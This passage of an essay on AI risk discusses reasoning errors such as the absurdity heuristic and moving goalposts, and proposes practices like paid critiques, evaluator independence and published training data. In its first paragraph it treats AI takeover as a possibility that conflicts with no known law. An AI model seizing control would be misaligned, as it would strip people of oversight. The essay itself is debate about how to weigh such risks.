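People also go wrong by rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd, a habit rationalists call the absurdity heuristic. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The heuristic saves a lot of time, since most claims that sound absurd are false, but it matters why a claim sounds absurd. Patent offices reject perpetual-motion machines because such machines conflict with well-tested physics. A takeover by AI conflicts with no known law, and sounds absurd mainly because it is unfamiliar or because we have seen it in films. Persuasion's essay emphasizes that AI takeover is a staple of science fiction, but trips to the Moon were also a staple of science fiction before people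 made them.

Another habit is to change the test once a machine has passed it. Early AI researchers regarded chess as a mark of human-like intelligence, but after Deep Blue won, many people decided that chess required only calculation. They may have discovered something real about chess, but we could tell a discovery from an excuse more easily if people said beforehand what they would conclude from a win. People who expect rapid AI progress change their tests too. Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for automated coding, though he announced the change and gave his reason.

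Demanding proof can amount to deciding not to act. If an epidemic doubles every three days, a health minister who waits until the hospitals are half full has three days before they are full. Mother Jones, which is fairly sceptical of the most extreme fears about AI, similarly argues that if the people with the shortest timelines are right, there is little time to wait for definitive evidence. The same could be said for any alarm, however foolish, so it is fair to ask someone who wants to wait what evidence they expect and whether it could arrive early enough to be useful.

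### Practices that help

The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in its model. Both practices make it harder for a group to forget its errors, though $500 is little for a critique that takes weeks. Funders could pay critics properly and in advance, and have someone outside the group choose them.

Conflict-of-interest rules also help. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) recommends that AI evaluators model themselves on older, well-established industries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, whereas the law gives bank supervisors access that a bank can't revoke. Zvi endorses a more immediate step suggested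 by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which is that Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it removed from METR's report.

Publishing data is better still, because readers then don't have to trust any particular evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text during the first stage of training. METR calculated that the prediction error had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025, and explained what further data it would need to interpret this. Anyone who suspects METR of bias can redo this calculation, but not most of METR's study of Anthropic.

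People on both sides could also write down what would change their minds, as the Forecasting Research Institute's participants did. Someone who thinks the fear of AI is science fiction might name a task that would worry them if an AI did it without help, such as running a profitable company for a year. They should also name someone from the other side to judge the result.
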